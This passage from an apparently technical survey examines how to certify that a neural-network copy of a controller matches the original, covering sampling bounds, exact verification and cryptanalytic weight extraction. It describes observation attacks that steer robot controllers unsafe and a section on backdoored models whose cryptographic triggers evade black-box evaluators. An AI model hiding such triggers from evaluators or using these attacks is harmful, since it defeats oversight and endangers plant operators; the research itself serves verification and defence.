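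The 95% confidence level means that a copy with more than 0.1% bad states would pass this test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that a copy that passes has a 95% probability of being good, because that probability also depends on what fraction of the copies tested are bad.

The copy can pass every test and still have a large error somewhere. Suppose its error forms a cone 1.5 high and 0.01 in radius somewhere in the square. The error exceeds 0.04 on 0.03% of the square, and 2,996 random tests all miss this region 41% of the time. The 0.1% bound on the region's area is still correct, but it doesn't limit the size of the error inside the region.

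The method still gives a bound when some tests fail. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) states the exact bound for k failures in n tests, which is the largest p for which the probability of k or fewer failures is at least δ. With one failure, the observer needs about 4,740 tests to reach a bound of 0.1%, compared with 2,996 with no failures.

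Trying several copies and keeping one that passes weakens the result. If ten copies each have slightly more than 0.1% bad states, the chance that at least one of them passes all 2,996 fresh tests is about 40%. Vincent and colleagues correct for this by requiring higher confidence for each copy. With ten copies, each has to pass at 99.49% confidence instead of 95%, which takes 5,276 tests without a failure.

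### A reactor controller tested on 34,980 runs

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, combined a predictive controller that tolerates small errors in its action with a statistical test of a neural network that copies it. They designed the controller for a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables. It is guaranteed to keep the reactor stable and within its constraints as long as its action, which ranges from 0 to 2, is off by at most 0.0051. They then calculated the controller's action at 1.6 million grid states and trained a network with 102 hidden neurons to copy it.

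Hertneck and colleagues validated the copy on whole runs instead of single states. Each run starts at a random state with the copy in control and ends when the reactor reaches a small region around its resting state, where a simpler controller with its own guarantees can take over. The run passes if the copy stays within 0.0051 of the original at every state. The statistics apply to runs because runs from independent starting states are independent, while consecutive states within a run are not.

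They used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the gap between the observed and true shares of passing runs. The probability that the two differ by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²), where n is the number of runs. For 34,980 runs and 99% confidence, t is 0.87 percentage points. Since 99.87% of the runs passed, the copy keeps the reactor stable and within its constraints from at least 99.0% of starting states, with 99% confidence.

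Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when failures are rare, because it allows for the much larger random variation of a share near 50%. About 45 of the 34,980 runs failed, and for that number the exact bound gives a true share of at least 99.8%. The difference is larger still when every test is clean:

| Share of good cases to establish | Confidence | Clean tests, zero-failure bound | Clean tests, Hoeffding |
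|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 461 | 26,492 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,996 | 1.84 million |
| 99.99% | 95% | 29,958 | 184 million |

The stated confidence of 99% is somewhat too high. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a number of runs fixed in advance, but the procedure adds more runs and checks again if the bound falls short of the target, and trains a new network if that keeps failing. Each further check is another chance to pass by luck. This makes no practical difference here, because only 45 runs failed, and about 350 would be expected to fail if the true failure rate were 1%.

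### The objection that every step has to succeed

Ganguly and Chatterjee object that a probabilistic guarantee does not ensure that the controller's optimisation problem stays solvable. The safety proof uses induction to show that if the problem has a solution at one step and the error in the action is within the tolerance, it will have a solution at the next. After a single larger error, the proof no longer guarantees a solution at later steps.

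The objection is decisive for tests of single states. If the state at each step of a run has a 0.1% chance of being bad, these chances add up to 100% over 1,000 steps, so the sum puts no useful limit on the chance that the run includes a bad state.

Testing whole runs answers much of the objection. In a run that passes, the error is within the tolerance at every step, so the induction holds. But Hertneck and colleagues guarantee nothing for up to 1% of starting states. Runs from those states may not fail, but because the reactor and the copy are both deterministic, a starting state that leads to a failure once will do so every time. An operator who restarts the reactor 100 times from random states could have up to a 63% chance of starting at least once from a state without a guarantee.

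One way to fully answer the objection is to bound the error at every state, as Ganguly and Chatterjee, Tokmak and colleagues, and Alsmeier and colleagues do with the methods described earlier.

Vincent and colleagues also give a probabilistic guarantee, but it covers how often the robot fails its task rather than the error in individual actions. They run the controller in a simulator and count the failures. This also works for robots whose movements are partly random or change abruptly on contact, where a Lipschitz constant may not exist. The method gives a failure rate per run, so it suits a user who can say what rate is acceptable.

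Other work tries to train a better copy. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2025) studies controllers that have several equally good actions in the same state. For example, a robot heading straight for an obstacle can pass it on the left or right. A network that minimises the average squared error learns the mean of the two actions and drives into the obstacle, and more data does not help. The paper's method first learns to predict the total future cost from each state. It then trains the copy to choose actions with a low predicted cost, so that it settles on one of the good actions.

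They prove that the copy converges to an optimal action at every sampled kind of state as the number of samples grows, assuming that training finds the exact minimum and that the network can represent a continuous optimal policy. For a finite number of samples, they prove stability if the errors in the predicted cost and in the copy's performance are bounded at every state. They suggest checking this condition with the validation method of Hertneck and colleagues, but that method establishes it only for most cases, so the stability theorem doesn't remove the objection.

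In their experiment, Milios and colleagues estimated the error bounds from the largest errors on the training data. Over 500 runs of 100 steps each, the simulated robot was inside the obstacle at 108 steps under the copy, compared with 861 under plain imitation. Some of these violations may have been unavoidable because a few runs started right next to the obstacle.

### Turning "most states" into "every state"

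If the error cannot change too quickly between nearby states, a large error at one state implies fairly large errors at all the states around it. These states form a region of known size, which random tests can find. For example, if the policy and the copy both have a Lipschitz constant of at most 10, the error changes by at most 20 per unit of distance.

1. Suppose the error exceeds 0.08 at some state s*.
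2. Within a distance of 0.04/20 = 0.002 of s*, the error is then still above 0.04.
3. This disc has an area of π × 0.002² = 0.0000126.
4. By the zero-failure formula, 2.996/0.0000126, or about 240,000 uniformly random tests, hit the disc with 95% probability.

If 240,000 tests show no error above 0.04, the observer can rule out errors above 0.08 with 95% confidence. In three dimensions, the disc becomes a ball with a volume of 3.4 × 10⁻⁸, and the observer needs about 90 million tests.

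These figures apply when s* is at least 0.002 from the edge of the state space. At a corner, only a quarter of the disc lies inside the square, and in three dimensions an eighth of the ball lies inside the cube. Covering the corners too takes about 950,000 tests in two dimensions and 720 million in three. The observer can instead draw tests from a slightly larger region, if the controller accepts those states and the steepness limit also holds there.

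More generally, the same calculation implies with 95% confidence that the largest error anywhere is at most 0.04 above the largest error in the tests. A copy that matches the original exactly in all 950,000 tests therefore meets the original claim of ψ = 0.04 for the whole square.

This requires an assumption about steepness, which the tests cannot justify, and a number of tests that again grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A regular grid rules out the same errors with certainty and needs fewer tests in low dimensions, about 125,000 in two dimensions and 82 million in three. Random sampling is mainly useful when the observer cannot choose the test states but knows that they come from a uniform distribution.

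Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar result for whether a model ignores certain inputs. In their example, the model has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and ten inputs that can each vary by 5%. Roughly 20,000 random evaluations detect a change of more than 1% in the output with over 90% probability. Ten inputs are manageable here because each range is so small that a region with a detectable change covers 40% of it, which is about one part in 9,500 of the combined range (0.4¹⁰). In the tank, the disc of radius 0.002 spans only 0.4% of each range. With ten state variables, finding a region that narrow would take more than 10²⁴ tests.

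### Most states under which distribution?

The guarantee holds for the distribution that the tests came from, but it can be useless for another. Suppose 2,996 uniform tests on the tank find no errors. The copy could still be wrong throughout a disc of radius 0.0178 around the resting state, because this disc covers just 0.1% of the square. Without disturbances, the tank is inside that disc after 20 steps from any starting state and stays there, so the copy would be wrong at almost every step of a long run despite being right at 99.9% of states.

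Tests on states from normal operation have the opposite weakness. If disturbances never push the tank more than 0.1 from its resting state, a copy can pass every test and still return nonsense everywhere else. The guarantee still holds for normal operation, but it doesn't cover a cold start or the response to a fault.

A limited mismatch between testing and use weakens the bound by a limited factor. If no region is more than 50 times as likely in use as in testing, a bound of 0.1% in testing becomes at most 5% in use. If the plant visits a region that the tests could never reach, no such factor exists.

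Vincent and colleagues handle the difference between a simulator and reality in a similar way. Their basic bound assumes that the simulator reproduces reality exactly, which they acknowledge is never quite true. If the real failure probability can be up to α higher than the simulated one, the bound rises by α. If α is one percentage point, 2,996 runs without a failure give a bound of 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and even an unlimited number of runs would leave it at 1%. In an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, they varied the randomness of the starting position, and the widened bounds held with the stated confidence whenever the failure rate rose by no more than α. They note that α may be difficult to choose, and it cannot be determined from simulated runs alone.

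### When the dangerous states are rare in testing and common in use

In the paper on black-box evaluation cited earlier, Srivastava also calculates how badly an evaluator can misjudge a system. He compares a safe model with one that misbehaves only on certain inputs, called triggers. An input is a trigger with probability ε in random testing and q in actual use. The evaluator has to estimate the risk, which is the average loss in use on a scale from 0 to 1. Let G be the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs.

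A passive evaluator draws m random inputs from the test distribution. With a probability of at least (1 − ε)^m, none of them is a trigger, and then the answers are the same for both models. Their risks differ by at least q·G, so no single estimate can be close to both. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models, the evaluator's average error is at least

(q·G/4)·(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose triggers make up one in a thousand test inputs but half of the inputs in use, and always cause the full loss, so G = 1. After 100 tests, the evaluator's estimate of the risk for one of the models is off by at least 0.125 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.113 on average, or about 11 percentage points, whatever method the evaluator uses. After 2,996 tests, the bound drops to 0.6 points because the tests have very probably included a trigger.

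For an adaptive evaluator, who chooses each input in the light of earlier answers, the bound is

(ε·G/4)·(1 − m·ε).

With the same numbers, this is only 0.0002, about 500 times smaller. The proof scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so no strategy finds them faster than guessing. But such triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so they add little to the risk. The adaptive bound therefore does not cover the more worrying case, in which triggers are rare in testing but common in use.

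To cover that case, Srivastava uses cryptography. Each input has two parts, and it is a trigger only if a secret function maps the second part to the first. Anyone with the key can produce triggers at will, but a tester without it can only guess. With 128-bit parts, a guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. The result relies on standard but unproven assumptions about such functions, and it fails if the tester can compute the function. The method doesn't work for a controller with two 12-bit sensors, because a tester can try all 16.8 million inputs.

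All these results assume that the two models behave identically on every input that isn't a trigger. A slight difference elsewhere could give the evaluator a hint. The passive bound also assumes that a trigger reveals the unsafe model immediately, although Srivastava also covers triggers with a less obvious effect. The models are worst cases built for the proofs, and the paper states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. But the passive bound doesn't require a deliberately planted trigger. It applies equally to the tank's leak rule if the level is almost never below 0.04 in testing but often is in use.

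### Who can work with "most states"

A guarantee for most states is enough when losses average out. The owner of a thousand identical heating systems may accept that one start in a thousand fails if the result is a cold room. The same rate would be unacceptable for a reactor that can explode, whose owner would need far more tests or a bound for every state. An auditor can use the guarantee to report how common a fault is under a stated distribution, but not to rule the fault out.

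The guarantee gives no protection when an adversary chooses the state, because it only limits the probability that a random state falls in a bad region. Even if that region covers only 0.1% of the square, an adversary who knows where it is can push the tank there.

Attackers who plan with a copy of the policy can also meet errors much more often than tests on random states suggest. If they search the copy for the most damaging sequence of interventions, the search favours states where the copy exaggerates the damage.

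Predicting ordinary operation is much easier. An eavesdropper can record runs of the plant, test the copy on fresh recordings and obtain a valid bound on its error in future runs under the same conditions. Occasional errors do the eavesdropper little harm.

Attackers can also do damage with a rough copy of a controller, without a guarantee on its error. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built stand-ins for controllers from 20 recorded episodes each and practice in a matching environment, without querying the real controllers or seeing their internals. They used the stand-ins to choose small changes to the sensor readings that would lead the real controllers into unsafe behaviour.

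The attack was tested at three strengths on each of five simulated tasks. In 12 of these 15 conditions, it caused more safety violations than random changes of the same size. In 7 of those 12, it also did more damage than attacks that used the real controller's internal estimates of reward and safety. On a small physical robot, the attack drove the robot off its track in 17 of 19 test drives. The robot stayed on the track in all 5 drives with random changes of the same size and in all 20 drives with no changes. The physical attack altered the processed sensor data inside the system, which requires more access than fooling the camera from outside.

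Fan and colleagues also built stand-ins from recordings of a different controller trained for the same task as the one under attack. Across 33 comparisons, the median damage was 1.03 times that of the attack based on the target's own recordings. For this kind of attack, the stand-in has to indicate which way a false reading will push the controller, and even an inaccurate stand-in can do that. The attacker also sees the real state at every step, so errors in the stand-in's predictions don't accumulate. A controller's owner is therefore little safer because nobody can certify a copy.

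In 3 of the 15 conditions, the attack did no better than random changes. For some controllers on a simulated driving task, the attackers' method failed with the controller's own recordings, which contained almost no unsafe steps, but worked with recordings from another controller. Controllers trained to drive more slowly had no violations at the two lower attack strengths. One controller whose training penalised strong reactions to small changes in its readings averaged 0.8 violations per episode, compared with 96.8 for the ordinary version. However, this kind of training cut the controller's normal performance by about half on a simulated drone task.

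## Closing the gap with a known formula, known weights or chosen queries

If the observer knows the policy's formula apart from a few numbers, as in the polynomial example earlier, a handful of samples can rule out every policy but one. Someone who has the weights of both the original and the copy needs no samples. An observer who knows only a network's layout, but can query it at any state, can often work out most of its weights.

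### A linear controller

Many controllers use linear feedback, which multiplies each component of the state's displacement from its resting value by a fixed number, called a gain, and adds the results. The formula is u = Kx, where u is the action, x is the displacement, and K contains the gains. The tank's policy has this form with K = (−2, −2), since it can be written as u = −2x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ = s₁ − 0.5 and x₂ = s₂ − 0.5.

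Suppose the observer knows the form and the resting state but not the gains k₁ and k₂. Two samples give two equations:

- At x = (0.3, 0.1) the action is −0.8, so 0.3k₁ + 0.1k₂ = −0.8.
- At x = (0.1, 0.2) the action is −0.6, so 0.1k₁ + 0.2k₂ = −0.6.

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives 0.5k₁ = −1, so k₁ = −2, and then k₂ = −2. The observer can now prove that the copy is exact at every state. With n state variables, n samples are enough if they are independent, meaning that no sampled state is a weighted sum of the others. A drone with 12 state variables needs 12 such samples instead of an impossibly large grid.

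A running plant may not supply linearly independent samples. If the tank moves straight towards its resting state from (0.3, 0.1), every state it visits is a multiple of (0.3, 0.1). The gain pairs (−2, −2) and (−3, 1) then both fit every sample, however many there are. But when the tank is full and cold, at x = (0.5, −0.5), the first pair returns 0 and the second returns −2.

Measurement noise can cause larger errors in the copy when the two sampled states are nearly parallel. Any state x is a combination α·x⁽¹⁾ + β·x⁽²⁾ of the sampled states, and the copy's action at x is the same combination of the recorded actions. If each recorded action is off by up to 0.001, the copy's action is off by up to (|α| + |β|) × 0.001, and nearly parallel samples can make α and β large. For the samples above, this bound is largest at the full, cold corner, where α = 3 and β = −4, so the uniform error is at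 most 0.007.

If the second sample is instead at (0.24, 0.079), where the tank might be one step after (0.3, 0.1), the directions of the two states differ by only 0.2 degrees. At the same corner, α is then about −532 and β about 667, so the same noise can cause an error of 1.2. Averaging repeated readings helps if their errors are random and independent, but cutting the error from 1.2 to 0.04 takes about 900 readings at each state.

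The formula can also be wrong. Suppose the valve can only move between −1 and 1, so the controller limits its action to that range. The first two samples fall within the range, so the observer again finds K = (−2, −2) and certifies an error of zero. But when the tank is full and hot, the copy returns −2 and the controller returns −1. An observer who knew only that the limits lay beyond ±0.8 could certify the copy wherever its action is between −0.8 and 0.8, which is 64% of the square. One query at the full, hot corner would reveal the limit, but a plant that works well rarely reaches that state.

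### Comparing two controllers from their weights

A cut-off is easy to include if the observer knows about it. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write it with two ReLUs. For limits of ±1 and a planned action v, this gives 1 − ρ(2 − ρ(v + 1)), where ρ is the ReLU. A linear controller with limits is therefore a small ReLU network, and their method can compare it with any other ReLU network.

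The method treats the uniform error as an optimisation problem: find the state s in S where the two controllers differ most. The difficulty is that each ReLU can be on or off. A mixed-integer program handles this with binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's input v always lies between a negative number m and a positive number M. Its output z then has to satisfy four conditions, in which β is the neuron's binary variable:

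- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ v
- z ≤ v − m(1 − β)
- z ≤ Mβ

If β = 1, the second and third conditions force z = v, and the first then requires v ≥ 0. If β = 0, the first and fourth force z = 0, and the second then requires v ≤ 0. All four conditions are linear, so once the binary variables are fixed, finding the largest error is an ordinary linear program.

The three-neuron bump from earlier shows what this achieves. Take two controllers that read only the liquid level t and differ by 30·ρ(t − 0.75) − 60·ρ(t − 0.80) + 30·ρ(t − 0.85). They agree at all ten samples. The three neurons have eight on/off combinations, of which four can occur:

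| Neurons that are on | Level t | Error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 0.75 to 0.80 | 30(t − 0.75) | 1.5 |
| First and second | 0.80 to 0.85 | 30(0.85 − t) | 1.5 |
| All three | 0.85 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

The uniform error is therefore exactly 1.5. The proof needs no Lipschitz constant and no coverage assumption, because it deals with whole intervals.

Together, two networks with 50 neurons each have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of binary values, about 10³⁰, which is too many to list. The solver instead lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program whose maximum is an upper bound on the true one. It then fixes one variable at 0 and at 1, solves both cases, and discards any case whose upper bound is below the largest error already found. To certify ψ, the solver can stop as soon as every remaining upper bound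 is at most ψ. Schwan and colleagues note that tighter values of m and M can speed this up, because the solver can discard cases sooner.

The worst case remains exponential in the number of neurons. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, explain that exact methods scale poorly to large, deep networks because the underlying problem is NP-complete. An owner might still prefer computation to testing, because the paper's attack found a weakness in a neural controller that exhaustive random simulation had missed.

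Schwan and colleagues also cover the case where the original controller is not a neural network but a predictive controller for a linear system with quadratic costs and linear constraints. The optimality conditions of such a controller's planning problem require each constraint either to hold with equality or to have no influence on the solution, and a binary variable for each constraint records which. The nonlinear reactor controllers from earlier sections fall outside this class. An engineer could approximate one of them with a function that the method can handle, but would then face the original problem of bounding the approximation's error.

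Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, use the same kind of program to compute exactly both the largest error between a ReLU network and a predictive controller and the Lipschitz constant of that error. If the largest error is small enough, the system under the network converges to a neighbourhood of its resting state. If the error also changes slowly enough near the resting state, the system converges to the resting state itself. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In their coupled-oscillator example, some networks that failed the second condition still behaved well. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) extends the exact calculation to systems whose dynamics are an uncertain blend of known linear models.

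Schwan and colleagues derive stability conditions that certify more networks in practice than an approach based on the largest error and its Lipschitz constant. Their conditions lead to a quadratic program, which is generally harder to solve. They tested the method on a controller for a power converter.

The exact comparison is useful to owners who want to replace a slow controller with a fast one, and to auditors who have access to both controllers. An attacker who has the original's weights doesn't need a copy, because they can run the original.

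### Faster comparisons of similar networks

When an exact comparison takes too long, the owner can calculate an upper bound on the error instead. The simplest method, bounding each policy's output separately and subtracting the ranges, gives a loose bound. Suppose the copy of the tank's policy is 2 − 2s₁ − 1.98s₂. The original's action lies between −2 and 2 and the copy's between −1.98 and 2, so the bound on the error is 4. Subtracting the formulas first gives an error of 0.02s₂, which is never more than 0.02 and therefore meets the threshold.

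Differential verification does this by carrying a bound on the difference between the two networks through every layer. For example, if two matching neurons both have negative inputs, both return zero, so their difference is zero. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) compares two copies of the same network this way and finds a difference of exactly zero, whereas bounding each copy separately accumulates errors.

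This works best when the networks have the same architecture and similar weights, as *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) notes. That paper replaces a network's activation functions with polynomials so the network can run on encrypted data, and bounds the resulting change in output. *SimCert* (2026) applies the same idea to compressed networks, whose weights stay close to the originals. A copy trained from samples usually has quite different weights, even when its actions are similar, so it benefits less.

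An upper bound above ψ doesn't show that the copy is wrong, because the bound may be too loose. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), which compares one network's outputs on two different inputs, runs each suspected counterexample through the network to check whether it is real. If it isn't, a branch-and-bound method can split the problem into smaller cases with tighter bounds.

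### How kinks reveal a network's weights

An observer without the weights may still be able to recover them with chosen queries. A ReLU network's output is linear except at kinks, where a neuron switches on or off. Measuring one kink accurately can determine that neuron's behaviour far from the kink.

Suppose a designer adds one neuron to the tank's controller, so that the policy becomes

π(s) = 2 − 2s₁ − 2s₂ − 0.5·ρ(2s₁ + 4s₂ − 3).

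The neuron switches at s = (0.5, 0.5), among other places. An observer who has found this state can take a small step Δ in both directions and calculate π(s + Δ) + π(s − Δ) − 2π(s). The linear part of the policy cancels, leaving only the kink:

| Step Δ | Result |
|---|---|
| (0.01, 0) | −0.01 |
| (0, 0.01) | −0.02 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | −0.03 |

The first two results show that the neuron's weight on s₂ is twice the size of its weight on s₁. The third result is the sum of the first two, so the weights have the same sign. If they had opposite signs, the third result would have been −0.01. The neuron therefore switches along the line s₁ + 2s₂ = 1.5, which passes through (0.5, 0.5) and crosses the whole square.

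The measurements don't determine the scale of the weights, but this doesn't matter because −0.5·ρ(2s₁ + 4s₂ − 3) and −ρ(s₁ + 2s₂ − 1.5) are the same function. They also don't determine which side of the line the neuron is active on, since ρ(v) and ρ(−v) have the same kink and differ only by the linear function v. Attackers need a separate step to recover the sign of v.

Attackers find kinks by comparing the network's slope at the two ends of a line segment. If the slopes differ, at least one neuron switches in between, and a search narrows down where. After recovering the first layer, attackers can calculate its outputs and treat them as the inputs to the second layer, and so on. A kink in a deeper layer reveals only the weights connected to neurons that are on at that point, so attackers have to combine measurements from many points.

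Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, list the usual assumptions of such attacks:

- The attacker knows the numbers of layers and neurons.
- The attacker can submit any input.
- The network returns its complete numerical output, calculated with 64-bit precision.
- The network is fully connected and uses ReLUs.

Newer work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recovered the architecture of every convolutional network they tested. These networks are common in image processing, and each neuron in them takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer.

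### What the attacks have recovered

In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a network with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. Their attack worked only on shallow networks, and its method of recovering signs took exponential time. A 2024 method made sign recovery much faster, but it was tested on deep networks under the assumption that the rest of the attack had already succeeded.

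Liu and colleagues found two reasons why the older attacks failed beyond the third hidden layer. First, if only two neurons are active in some early layer, everything that passes through it varies in at most two directions, so measurements at one point cannot determine three unknown weights in a later layer. They solved this by combining the possible solutions from different points. In the fourth layer of one network, this raised the share of useful kinks that the attack could use from about 6% to at least 90%. Second, the older attacks misclassified neurons in deeper layers as neurons in the layer under attack, so they added tests to filter these out.

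In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recovered networks that return only a label, such as "shirt" or "boot". They followed the boundary between two labels, which bends where a neuron switches. Such a network resembles a controller that chooses from a short list of actions. The table shows the complete attacks from both papers, on networks that classify small images.

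| Attack | Hidden layers | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, objects | 8 layers of 8 neurons | 930 million | Relative error of at most 0.000364 on about 73% of inputs |
| Liu and colleagues, digits | 8 layers of 8 neurons | 300 million | Relative error of at most 0.00003 on about 75% of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues, digits | 4 layers of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion | Same label on 98.477% of test inputs |
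| Ito and colleagues, digits | 6 layers of 16 neurons | 106 billion | Same label on 99.948% of test inputs |
| Ito and colleagues, clothing | 4 layers of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion | Same label on 100.000% of test inputs |
| Ito and colleagues, clothing | 6 layers of 16 neurons | 106 billion | Same label on 99.744% of test inputs |

These are accurate copies of small networks. For an action of 2, a relative error of 0.000364 is an absolute error of less than 0.001, far below the tank's threshold of 0.04. The attack on the object classifier took about 19.5 hours on a desktop processor. When Liu and colleagues tried a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, the attack stopped at the seventh layer, where it recovered only 12 of the 16 neurons, at low precision.

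Wider networks are also becoming easier to attack. One step of label-only extraction is matching measurements to their neurons. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) cut the time to match 2,000 measurements from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute. They also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a classic image classifier, from about 2.1 billion labels.

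Defences have not worked well. TraintoDefend, a 2025 method, trains neurons to have similar weights so that attackers cannot tell them apart. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that it worked mainly because the existing attack used a weak matching rule. With 784 inputs, the rule assigned two measurements to the same neuron if as few as ten of their weight ratios agreed. A stricter rule that compares all the available weights raised recovery of the protected first layer from 0% to 100% on six networks. The experiments cover only that layer, but it is the one the defence's designers recommend protecting.

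Rounding the outputs is not enough either, because attackers can take larger steps. Suppose the tank's controller rounds its action to the nearest 0.001. Each result in the kink example can then be off by up to 0.002. With steps of 0.01, the ratio of the two weights could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.75, but steps of 0.1 narrow it to between 1.94 and 2.07. Larger steps stop working when they cross a second kink.

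### Why a recovered network is not a certificate

Cryptographers call the goal of these attacks functional equivalence. In the strictest sense, which Liu, Ma and colleagues use, the copy must match the original's output on every input. The experiments use a weaker definition, which requires the copy's error to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For the object classifier, δ is 0.26, so the definition allows an error of any size on 26% of inputs.

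A few missing weights can affect the output for many inputs. For the object classifier, Liu and colleagues recovered 99.9% of the weights that can influence its output, but the output for about 27% of inputs depends on at least one of the rest. One missing weight in the fourth layer affects the output for 23% of inputs. More queries don't always help, because a weight doesn't affect the measurements if the neuron it comes from is off wherever the neuron it leads to switches. In a test on the digit classifier, all 8 of these "unreachable" weights were still missing after the number of kinks was doubled, while the number of other missing weights fell from 11 to 5.

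The label-only results have a similar limit, because Ito and colleagues tested agreement on 100,000 inputs drawn from a normal distribution, which look like random noise rather than digits or clothes. If the labels agree on all 100,000, the zero-failure formula from the previous section bounds the rate of disagreement at 0.003% with 95% confidence, but only for noise of this kind. The lowest agreement, 98.477%, came from a network in which the attack had recovered all 64 hidden neurons, so missing neurons cannot explain that network's disagreements, though small numerical errors might.

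Neurons that rarely switch are a more basic obstacle to a uniform bound. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) call a neuron dead if it is almost always off and persistent if it is almost always on. They trained 20-layer networks and looked for the most extreme such neurons in each layer. The probability of seeing one in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth, and so did the chance of finding its kinks. An attack that has to see every neuron switch can therefore need exponentially many queries.

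They solve this by recovering a persistent neuron's effect from kinks in the next layer. While the neuron is on, it is a linear function, so the attacker can merge it with the weights that follow. The merged copy reproduces the original's output only as long as the neuron stays on. Suppose the tank's controller contains 100·ρ(s₁ − 0.01), which is on for 99% of the square. A copy that uses 100(s₁ − 0.01) instead is exact there but wrong by 1 when the tank is empty.

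A dead neuron is harmless if it is off at every state in S, but an attacker may be unable to distinguish it from one that switches on somewhere unexpected. For example, the last neuron of the five-neuron bump around (0.8, 0.3) is on only in a diamond that covers 0.5% of the square. Everywhere else it is off, so the kinks of the four neurons before it don't appear in the policy's output. A search along a line that crosses the diamond can still miss the bump, because both ends of the line lie outside the diamond. If the rest of the policy is linear, the slopes at the two ends are equal and the search finds no kinks.

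The attacks are consistent with the worst-case result of Berner and colleagues, whose proof relies on networks with a single bump hidden in one tiny cell. In the trained networks that Liu's and Ito's teams attacked, most neurons switch often enough for a search to find them. The attacks recover these neurons accurately but don't rule out a hidden bump.

An attacker who knows the number of neurons can sometimes rule out a hidden bump by accounting for all of them. Suppose a controller reads only the liquid level and has one hidden layer with three neurons, so it has at most three kinks. If exact answers show a kink in each of three separate intervals, no neuron is left to make a bump anywhere else. Two samples on each straight stretch then determine the policy, and the attacker can prove that the copy is exact. If the samples show only two kinks, the third neuron may be dead, or it may switch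 just beyond the last sample. For example, 100·ρ(t − 0.98) has no effect at any level up to 0.98 but adds 2 when the tank is full.

### Queries to a running plant

Someone who watches a running plant can rarely choose the inputs that these attacks need. Liu and colleagues searched for kinks among inputs with values from −1,000 to 1,000, whereas a tank's sensors report only physically possible levels and temperatures. An attacker could choose the controller's inputs by forging sensor readings, but each query would then move a real valve. If the controller acts ten times a second, 930 million queries take about three years and 106 billion take over 300 years.

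An attacker who obtains an identical controller can query it on a workbench, without a plant and perhaps much faster. Even then, the results for image classifiers may not carry over, because the networks in the table have at least 784 inputs and the tank's controller has two. Inputs around a single state can vary in only two directions, so if four neurons in a layer are on, measurements there cannot determine all four weights that lead from them to a neuron in the next layer.

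Passive observation can still reveal part of a ReLU controller. If the tank's resting state lies inside one of the policy's linear pieces, small disturbances in different directions give enough independent samples to work out the gains of that piece. These samples don't show how the controller behaves once an attacker pushes the tank into another piece.

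## Closing the gap with knowledge of the reward and the dynamics

An attacker who can only watch a plant may still know what its designers wanted the controller to achieve. In reinforcement learning, designers express this goal as a reward, which is a score for each step of a run. An algorithm then adjusts the controller's weights by trial and error to raise the average total reward per run. Sajid and colleagues use approximate knowledge of the reward and the dynamics to replace the infinitely many policies that fit the samples with a finite list of candidates.

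### What the attacker knows

The controller is a neural network π_θ, where θ stands for all its weights and biases. Training tries to maximise

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γᴴ·r_H].

Here rₖ is the reward at step k, γ is a discount factor below 1, and H is the length of a run. E is the average over runs, which can differ because the plant's response may be partly random. The dynamics affect J because they determine which states a run visits.

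The attacker wants a copy that is within ψ of the trained controller π_θ* at every state. They passively record states and actions, and the study requires no minimum number of samples or level of coverage. They also know the network's architecture, a bounded set Θ that contains θ*, and an approximation of J that is off by at most m̄ for every θ in Θ. The bound m̄ covers errors in the assumed dynamics, reward and starting states, as well as the error from averaging over finitely many simulated runs. The attacker does not need to know the initial weights or the settings of the training algorithm.

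Knowing the reward and the dynamics helps because training follows the gradient g(θ), the list of slopes of J in each parameter direction. If training ended at a critical point, where every slope is zero (as at a peak of J), then θ* cannot be a parameter setting with a nonzero gradient. A bump in the policy usually lowers the reward, so the gradient there is not zero and training would have flattened the bump.

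### Listing the candidates

The first phase takes place offline, without any observations of the real controller:

1. Lay a grid over the parameter set Θ. At each grid point, estimate the slope of J in direction j by increasing parameter j by a small step c and dividing the change in the approximate J by c.
2. Fit a function ĝⱼ, a weighted sum of kernels, to the estimated slopes.
3. Calculate a margin eⱼ, the most by which ĝⱼ can differ from the true slope anywhere in Θ.
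4. Ask a solver for parameters where every ĝⱼ lies between −eⱼ and eⱼ, and which are at least a distance b from every candidate found so far. Repeat until the solver proves that none are left.

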